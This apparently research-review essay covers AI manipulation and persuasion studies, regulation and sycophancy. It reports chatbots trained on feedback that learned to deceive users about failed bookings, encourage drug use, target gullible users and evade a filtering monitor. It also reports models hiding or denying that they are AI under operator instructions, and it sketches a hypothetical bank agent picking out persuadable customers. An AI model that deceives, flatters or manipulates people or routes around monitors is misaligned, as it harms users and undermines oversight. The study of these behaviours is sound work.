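In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily. The chatbot instead exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, and some of them can reasonably be expected to have a heart attack or something similar. The ban applies if the company did not take appropriate precautions, even though it intended none of this.

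According to the European Commission's online text of *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, a provider need not intend significant harm. But it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission also doesn't regard a technique as purposeful if the manipulative behaviour is incidental and the provider has taken suitable measures against likely harm. Krook concludes that the Act in effect treats intention as foreseeability.

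The guidelines aren't binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, so a court could still read "purposefully" more strictly. The ban on manipulation remains after the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The two practices added to Article 5 concern sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. About a year after the Article 5 bans took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The ban may not help the woman with $1,000 much anyway, since a poor choice of fund would probably not count as significant harm.

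### Training for a thumbs-up

The claim about danger fails if a system without an aim can still push people consistently in a harmful direction. That direction can come from a system's own goal, but it can also come from an operator's instructions. In the fund experiment, GPT-5 mini promoted whichever fund the researchers named, though it gained nothing from the investors' choices. A person still chose the direction in that case, but training can also produce a direction that nobody chose.

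In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to earn a thumbs-up from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers collected conversations with especially good or bad ratings, trained the chatbot towards the good ones and away from the bad ones, and then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

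The simulated users talked to the chatbot in four settings. Some told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Some wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool was broken, which only the chatbot could see. Some asked whether to try something risky for the first time, and others asked for its opinion on a political issue. At first, the chatbot behaved well, except sometimes when people asked about risks. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, telling people that failed bookings had gone through, and leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices. It also learned to agree with even the most extreme political views.

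It isn't very surprising that a chatbot learns to flatter simulated users designed to reward flattery, so the researchers ran another version of the therapy experiment in which only 2% of users rewarded it. Their background information implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the therapist. The rest came across as independent and gave good ratings for good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful urges in the gullible users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It also did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so some other difference between the groups was enough for it to tell them apart.

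Suppose a chatbot is trained to get good ratings from 100 users, 98 of whom reward honesty and two of whom reward encouragement. If it is honest with everyone, it gets 98 good ratings, and if it encourages everyone, it gets two. If it is honest with the 98 and encourages the other two, it gets all 100. Training therefore leads the chatbot to single out the vulnerable, much as the con man does, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone and no interest in who the two people are.

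After training in which 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. It makes sense that the tests missed the misbehavior, because they weren't designed to imitate the few users who triggered it.

The researchers then tried two kinds of safeguard. They mixed ordinary safety training data into each round, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

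The other safeguard was a second AI, GPT-4o-mini, which looked for harmful conversations and kept them from being used as good examples in training. The researchers tried four versions: one used a general instruction, one a list of principles, one a five-point scale of harm, and one also trained the chatbot away from the conversations the filter rejected. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking experiments, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter was much worse at recognising this as harmful, so training continued to reward it. Even when the filter removed the worst conversations, the chatbot could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left.

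Williams and colleagues also let a trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, and it often planned to deceive her for that reason. Under the functional definition, that looks a lot like intent. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its answer, and the training may have taught it to produce excuses, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

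The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real users would cause it, because it used no feedback from real people. Williams and colleagues thought that testing this on people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead their raters, though with lower stakes. The original chatbot was also tiny compared with the leading models of 2026, but using a larger model might not have prevented these behaviours, since they also emerged in models more than three times its size.

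### Training for sales, votes and attention

Rewards other than approval can also have this effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for customers, voters and readers. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They had instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who chose between competing messages for each product, candidate or article, and the researchers trained the model on the winning message. In a version that usually worked better, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

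The table shows that version's results on products, candidates and articles that weren't used in training. A trained model no better than the original would win 50% of contests against it. Another AI, GPT-4o, judged whether each message misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
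|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models also encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often on social media. In one sales pitch, the trained model advertised a watch case made of soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

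The paper's summary makes the changes sound larger by reporting them relative to low starting rates, so Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% becomes 188.6% more disinformation. The summary also reports that a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, but these results shouldn't be combined, because the votes were Llama's and the disinformation came from Qwen under a different training method.

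El and Zou's figures suggest a looser link between success and dishonesty than the bargain they describe, in which models gain an audience by becoming less honest. Llama won about six more sales contests in every hundred than it would have by chance, while its share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a contest it would otherwise have lost, this would explain very little of the gain. On social media, Llama attracted more readers while becoming more accurate. So dishonesty seems to have been mostly a by-product of training for success, and not an inevitable one. It is still worrying, because a company that measured only its sales would see no reason to remove it.

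This study also used a simulated audience for training, but El and Zou checked one result with people. They showed participants pairs of sales pitches, one by the trained Llama and one by the original. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, people said that the trained model's pitch would make them more likely to buy. The gain in persuasiveness therefore carried over to humans, though the test doesn't show whether false claims contributed to it. The participants also never received the watch case, so they couldn't discover what it was made of. In a real market, such discoveries would lead to some returns and bad reviews, whereas disappointed voters usually have to wait until the next election to respond.

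### Two parties confirming each other

A chatbot can also come to push a user toward a harmful belief within a single conversation. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the belief the bot confirms depends largely on the user's first few statements. Training may make a real chatbot agreeable in this way, but it doesn't determine what the user ends up believing.

Krook describes a similar process in the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023, after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. He was in despair about the climate, and according to press reports, the chatbot systematically reinforced that despair. Krook calls this mirroring. The man was already unwell, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed, although his widow believes he would still be alive without it. Krook observes that the chatbot's makers wanted a product that held people's attention,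 and a user's death does nothing for that. People often try to detect manipulation by asking who benefits, but nobody appears to have benefited in this case.

### What a lack of goals rules out

The reassuring argument is still partly right, because a chatbot without goals talks to whoever opens it and doesn't seek out lonely people, though lonely people may well come to it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained treated gullible users differently, but it had no way of finding them.

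It also couldn't plan across conversations. A con man may spend weeks earning someone's trust before he mentions money, but training that rewards a chatbot only for its next reply or two doesn't reward that kind of patience. Carroll and colleagues expect manipulation to become more of a problem when systems learn to maximise rewards over longer periods, since addiction, for example, takes more than one step to develop. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding chatbots over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is only weak evidence that longer periods are safe.

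The errors of a system without goals don't push people in a common direction. A sycophantic chatbot may make a thousand users more confident of a thousand different things. This can be disastrous for some of them, but it won't swing an election or move everyone's savings into the same fund. Those outcomes require something that makes the errors push people the same way, such as an operator's instruction or a reward for selling one product.

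The chatbot described so far answers a question and then keeps no record of the person who asked it. As of late 2026, companies also run language models as agents, which pursue an assigned goal over many steps, using tools and keeping notes. Suppose a bank tells an agent to bring a million dollars into the riskier fund by the end of the month and gives it the customers' old messages. The agent would push everyone on the list towards that fund, and it could start with the customers who seem easiest to persuade. It could write to the woman with $1,000 because she once mentioned her brother, record that she hesitated, and try again on the day she gets paid.

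The agent in this example chooses its victims, plans across conversations and pushes in one direction, but it doesn't want the million dollars any more than the chatbot did. It would also have intent in the functional sense, since it would plan its messages around an objective and adjust them to the results. The bank wouldn't have to tell it to target gullible people, because a competent search for buyers will find them if they are the most likely to buy. Carroll and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, using Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, as an example where manipulating people helps reach a goal that doesn't mention manipulation.

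The example is invented, and a well-trained agent might refuse the job or do it honestly. But it shows that the chatbot's short horizon and lack of an assignment protected people more than its lack of desires did. Some narrower protections remain. An agent with only the goals people give it won't persuade anyone in order to gain power or avoid being switched off, unless that serves its task. (Whether an AI might come to persuade people for its own ends is a question about catastrophic risk.) Agents working for different companies will also pull customers in different directions, and the bank that assigned the task can choose to call it off.

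## How much depends on the instructions the AI is given?

A bank that wants its chatbot to favour one fund can add a sentence to the system prompt, which customers won't see, instead of training a new model. It can reverse the instruction next week. In the *Science* study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues made models up to 51% more persuasive through post-training and up to 27% through prompts, which take minutes to write and require no technical skill.

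### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro is the largest test of how much these instructions matter. Akbulut and colleagues gave two versions of the model a covert goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or make up information. About a third of the participants talked to each version for at least five exchanges, and the rest read cards that presented only one side.

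The researchers ran the experiment with 3,603 people on public policy, 3,309 on finance and 3,189 on health. They counted how many people crossed the midpoint of the scale. They also counted a view as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already on the model's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

People in each experiment could also take two actions. In finance, they could ask to discuss their plan with a professional adviser and could invest a bonus of about a dollar in the plan. In health, they could ask to consult an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts.

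| Outcome | Cards | Hidden aim, told not to deceive | Hidden aim, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: view flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: willing to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: preference flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
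| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Preference for a fund grew stronger in 49% of people given the manipulative model and 17% of those given the cards, an odds ratio of 4.76, the largest in the study. Both versions of the model also led more people to invest their bonus. The effects on requests for an adviser, donations and both health actions were small enough to be due to chance.

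### More manipulation, similar success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is how much those tactics change people's beliefs or behaviour. In the policy conversations, the manipulative prompt more than tripled the share of replies that used such tactics, from 8.8% to 30.3%. But flipped views rose only from 46% to 49%, and strengthened views from 55% to 56%. So how often a model uses manipulative tactics is a poor predictor of how many people will change their minds.

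One likely reason is that the hidden aim had already produced most of the effect. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that giving their model a list of tactics added little to the effect of its hidden objective. People who talked to the model with a hidden objective also missed out on help that a neutral assistant would have given them. In the shopping scenarios, people switched to the best option in 31.7% of cases after talking to the neutral assistant, but in only 5.3% after talking to the one with a hidden objective.

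The tactics may also have worked against each other. The AI judge often found appeals to fear and guilt, which may have backfired, alongside "othering", which means blaming or disparaging another group. People tended to change their views more in conversations with othering, or with attempts to make them doubt sources such as the news. These are only correlations, and the researchers tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

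A third possibility is that the judge's list left out the tactics that mattered. Most of the eight tactics on it are unpleasant, and it doesn't include flattery or charm. When Sabour and colleagues gave their model a wider choice of tactics, it mostly used pleasant ones. It tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies about personal difficulties and used guilt trips in 5%. The judge's list also omits playing down the alternatives, which seemed to matter most in the experiment with sponsored books. The version of Gemini with a rate of 8.8% may therefore have steered people in ways the judge didn't count.

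This finding covers only the policy conversations, because the researchers didn't count tactics in the others. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did significantly better than the other on three of the four measures of belief. In health, for example, it flipped 55% of people's preferences, compared with 41% for the other version. We can't attribute this to the tactics, because the other version also had to avoid deception, and the difference may have come from the freedom to make things up. The two versions did not differ significantly on any measure of action in any domain.

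An AI given a hidden aim can also use manipulative tactics that nobody asked for. In simulated conversations, with another language model playing the participants, Akbulut and colleagues added a version of Gemini that had no hidden aim and was told only to help the person decide. It used a manipulative tactic in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% for the version with a hidden aim and a ban on deception, and 64.5% for the version told to manipulate. The last two rates are more than twice as high as with real people, so the simulated rates are probably too high, but the gap between 1.9% and 22.3% is hard to explain without the hidden aim.

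These results matter for how companies test their models. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory threshold that DeepMind has added to its safety framework to identify models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways. Searching transcripts only for threats and guilt trips could miss a polite model that changes just as many minds, and measuring only changed minds could miss a model that frightens people without persuading them.

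### Health, and the trouble with comparisons

In health, the model told not to deceive did worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. This may be partly because the cards were formatted as user reviews, but participants also rated the model's knowledge at only 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its built-in caution about medical subjects made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. With the manipulative prompt, the knowledge rating rose to 3.3, so that prompt may have helped partly by making the conversation less dull.

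King reports that the AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, which is true relative to the cards. But the manipulative model strengthened the preferences of 59% of people in health, more than in policy or finance. Health looks resistant largely because the cards did so well there. The raw percentages aren't a fair comparison either, since some people would have changed their minds about a sleeping tablet without any persuasion. A control group that read nothing would have settled whether people are harder to manipulate about health.

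The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, even though their views were less likely to grow stronger. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another.

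That advice is sensible, but the figures don't show that AI manipulates Indians more easily. The comparisons pool people across the groups instead of comparing the model with the cards within each country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and pay regardless of what they had read. They also discussed different policies and chose between different funds.

### Arguing for a falsehood

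An operator might give a model a worse aim than selling a fund, such as promoting a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments on conspiracy theories, with 3,996 Americans in total. A model argued for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about, and in three of the experiments the researchers allowed it to invent evidence. The researchers also checked the theories and rated 91% of them false.

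A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed by the researchers raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The rise and fall did not differ significantly in size for either version, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. The safeguards also made little difference, since both versions tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

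Arguing for the truth was more effective in some other respects. Arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's mind dramatically. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7% moved that far towards one. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts. After a model argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, though that might be chance. People seem more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe in private, although nobody published anything in this experiment.

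But participants showed little sign of noticing which model was misleading them. They rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against, and in the first experiment their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments for. They may have enjoyed having their suspicions confirmed, since they had chosen theories they found partly credible.

Corrections worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were close to ideal. People misled by a chatbot at home don't get this kind of correction, which came within minutes from a model that had the full transcript and the first model's instructions.

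### Instructions and training that hold a model back

Instructions can limit harmful persuasion as well as direct it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of its case for conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds, but its case against them remained about as strong as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. GPT-4o was therefore more persuasive against conspiracy theories than for them, which it had not been without the instruction.

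The researchers then tried four newer models with no such instruction. The table compares all the versions they told to argue for a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
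| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined the task in another 15.6%, so people who were supposed to hear the case for a conspiracy left believing it less. OpenAI had evidently trained something into this model that GPT-4o lacked. The other three companies' models did as they were told. Claude persuaded people at least as well as Gemini with less than half the share of false claims, which is further evidence that a persuasive model doesn't need to lie much. (All three also wrote far more than GPT-4o, and so could make more claims.)

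GPT-5.2's refusals can protect people from an operator who wants to mislead them. An accuracy prompt can't, because such an operator won't write "use only accurate arguments" in the system prompt. The prompt helps an honest company avoid misleading customers by accident, and Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. A refusal that comes from training remains when the operator changes the prompt, but further training can remove it. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a safety research group, had trained further so that it would rarely refuse. Anyone with the skill and access to do the same to another model can remove many of its developer's safeguards.

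### "Never say you are AI"

Operators can also tell a model to hide information from users. The models in the book experiment concealed a sales motive when told to, which made them somewhat less persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested a simpler kind of concealment, hiding from users that they are talking to a machine.

For *RealityTest* (2026), Anna Gausen, Sarenne Wallbridge and colleagues at AISI asked 784 people in 49 countries how they would find out whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies were direct questions about this. Others included asking whether the conversation partner was married or suggesting a video call. The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, an AI companion or a scammer on a dating site.

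The system prompts for these roles contained no instructions about hiding or admitting anything, yet the share of replies in which a text model plainly said it was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. The share was 13% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5.1. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a user might get a clear answer to one phrasing and an evasive answer to another.

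The team varied the instructions given to the three best text models and the three best speech models. With no role, the models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of replies. Giving them a role reduced this to between 52% and 78%, and telling them to stay in character reduced it further. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI", the rate fell to between 3% and 27%. AISI reports that Claude Opus's rate fell from nearly 90% to under 5%.

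In these figures, the researchers counted an answer as disclosure only if it was explicit, so a model that changed the subject scored the same as one that claimed to be human. But other evidence suggests that outright lies are common. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models, and all of them concealed that they were AI when an operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when doing so helped with their task.

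### Who holds the power

The operator decides what the model is for and can change that purpose without telling anyone. The developer decides which of the operator's instructions the model will obey. In these experiments, developers differed widely in how they used that power. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while its competitors mostly agreed to. None of the models that AISI put under pressure reliably admitted to being an AI. The user can't read or edit the system prompt, and can only add requests to a conversation whose purpose the operator has already set.

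The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require services to reveal that users are talking to an AI, so a company that tells its chatbot to deny this may be breaking the law. But somebody has to discover the instruction before the law can be enforced, and a company can leave a label off its own website. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that developers make the model disclose that it is an AI, through training or through a filter that operators can't easily remove. The model could still play a part, such as answering yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", as long as it also said that it was an AI when someone asked.

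This approach is promising for questions with a clear answer. Whether a chatbot is an AI is one such question, and most of the conspiracy theories in the experiments were false, so a developer can say what the model should have done. A rule against a hidden aim is much harder to write. A shop may reasonably want its assistant to mention its own products, and a bank that sells two funds has to describe them somehow. Telling the model to be accurate wouldn't help much, since it can slant a comparison with true statements.

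A developer could at least train models to answer truthfully when a customer asks whether they have instructions to favour a product. None of these experiments tested how models answer that question. If the woman with $1,000 asked her bank's chatbot today, she would have little reason to trust a "no", because one sentence from the operator is enough to make most models hide something much simpler.

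## Are users protected by their own control over the conversation?

The woman with $1,000 can't see the bank's instructions, but she has powers that a salesman's customer lacks. She decides whether to start the conversation, and she can leave halfway through without being rude. She words the question and can ask it differently if she dislikes the answer. Before acting on a reply, she can reread it, ask a rival chatbot what is wrong with it, or wait a week. This control seems to make using the chatbot more like reading a book than dealing with a con man at the door.

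A user may even want the influence. Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot to help him quit and tells it to show no mercy. It describes his lungs in detail and brings up his daughter's asthma whenever he wavers. Akbulut and colleagues' AI judge would probably find appeals to fear and guilt throughout the transcript. But he asked for them, knows their purpose, and chose the goal they serve. The influence is open and his fear fits the danger, so neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle would have much reason to call it manipulation.

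The smoker's consent covers being bluntly urged to quit, but it doesn't cover a preference for one brand of nicotine patch that the operator is paid to promote, because he doesn't know about that preference. His consent also means little if he can no longer bring himself to end the conversation. Whether control over the conversation protects users therefore depends on how they actually use their freedom to question, check and leave, which researchers have begun to measure.

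### What people ask for

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. The first two authors worked on the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models classified and summarised the conversations. They rated each one's disempowerment potential, the risk that it distorts the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions.

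| What the conversation may distort | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to say what is right | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential was rare. Severe potential for distortion of reality, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 of these daily at that rate. The rate is low partly because many people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships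 and lifestyle.

In most of the risky conversations, users had control and used it to ask for the kind of response they got, and then for more of it. Some asked "am I wrong" or "does he love me", and Claude called their partners toxic or narcissistic and told them to leave. Others asked what to text someone they were dating. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and an instruction to wait three to four hours, and they sent the message with few changes and came back for the next one. Few users pushed back. In the conversations that risked distorting users' view of reality, Claude mostly agreed with suspicions they already had and seldom invented anything. Users built on its agreement, and their claims usually grew more elaborate as the conversation went on.

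Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it and came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly had no regrets, even after ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.

Their ratings fit this pattern. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when the transcript contained signs, often including regret, of a distorted judgement or action, but above average when it contained signs that the user had come to believe something false. A thumbs-down therefore protects users only against harms they notice, and a company that trains its model on approval would be rewarding unnoticed harms.

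A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that position. Someone writing to his landlord in a second language may ask an AI for the full text of the letter, and it may say exactly what he means. A woman who asks whether her partner is abusive may get a firm yes because he is abusive. Transcripts rarely show what users valued beforehand, and they show what users did afterwards only if the users come back and mention it.

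The signs of actual harm are therefore probably an undercount. At the published rates, they come to roughly 720 conversations with false beliefs and 270 with distorted actions. But people also regret messages that their friends helped them write, and without knowing how often, it's hard to say whether Claude is a worse adviser than a friend. The classification is also rough. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

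### How a question shapes its answer

Users can get one-sided answers even when the operator does nothing to cause them. If the woman asks why the robotics fund is better for someone her age, her question assumes that it is, and a reply that accepts the assumption will list reasons. If she describes a quarrel with her brother about money, the chatbot has only her account of him. If she adds, "I'm not being unreasonable, am I?", her wording shows which answer she hopes for. Each reply also draws on the conversation so far, so a slant at the start can carry through to the end.

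An AI model can flatter users even when they admit fault. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong. A reply that her actions make sense contradicts her, but it is still what she wanted to hear.

But the user's wording can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had voted to be at fault. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, although the human voters had read the same one-sided accounts and blamed the writer. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers selected the posts by the human verdict, so the humans could not have done badly. In the version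 that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder quotes a case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top answer on Reddit was that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

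Models can also improve on a poor question. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of financial advice in which AI brought up liquidity, meaning how quickly a person could get at their money, in 83% of its replies, although only 6% of users had mentioned it. A good adviser does the same, but this also shows a limit to how well users are protected by controlling the conversation. A person can't ask about a risk she has never heard of, so whether it comes up depends on the model and its operator. Her control over the wording therefore helps her least on unfamiliar subjects.

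### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran two randomised experiments, each with about 800 participants, to test how such agreement affects people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault, and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a live model set up to be either sycophantic or not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

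| Difference made by the sycophantic AI (points on a 7-point scale) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, as one might expect, since they knew far more about those than any chatbot did. But half a point is still a noticeable drop in willingness to apologise after one conversation. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem to come from a few gullible people. In the *Science* version, covering three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues again found that a single exchange made people less willing to take responsibility.

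Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar preference in discussions of opinions, where people gave the most sycophantic AI 4.47 out of 5 for respect and the objective one 3.66. But they averaged slightly more exchanges with the objective version (3.57) than with the sycophantic one (3.28), so people apparently tolerate frankness even when they don't enjoy it.

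Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with franker advice, but did not compare either with no advice. The franker model mentioned the other person and their point of view more often, so part of the gap may come from that model persuading people to apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggested that a flattering adviser may still be better than none. Cheng and colleagues also measured only intentions, so it is unknown how many participants went on to apologise.

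### Arguing back

Users can tell a chatbot when they disagree with it, but experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest that people do this less with an AI than they would with a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's initial opinion, so only the belief about the partner differed.

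People who thought they were talking to an AI voiced less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino suggests that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see no point in trying with a machine. Arguing strengthens people's resistance to persuasion by making them come up with reasons for what they already think, and people who just listen don't get this benefit.

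Predictions based on this explanation came true. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they gave people the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants read a one-way message, because they couldn't argue with either kind of partner.

The effect may not extend to every subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which talking to an AI weakened dubious beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Perhaps the partner's identity matters less for questions of evidence than for questions of taste. AI can also win without the advantage that Tomaino found. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, the AI beat debaters and canvassers even though nobody told participants which kind of partner they had.

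Arguing with a chatbot is also a poor way to find out whether it is right. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case by challenging them. The more they pushed, the more strongly the model defended its original answer. A sycophantic model might have given in. Neither reaction shows the user whether the answer was correct.

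### Leaving

Being able to close the chat window protects a person only if she is willing to do it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how a month of daily conversations affects that willingness. They took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Adding the pattern made the model warm, humorous and inclined to talk about feelings and experiences of its own. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions of the model by varying the strength of the pattern.

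They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about politics. At first, people found the companion-like versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the tool-like ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had gradually tired of the companion-like versions and grown fonder of the tool-like ones. They never found the companion-like versions more helpful.

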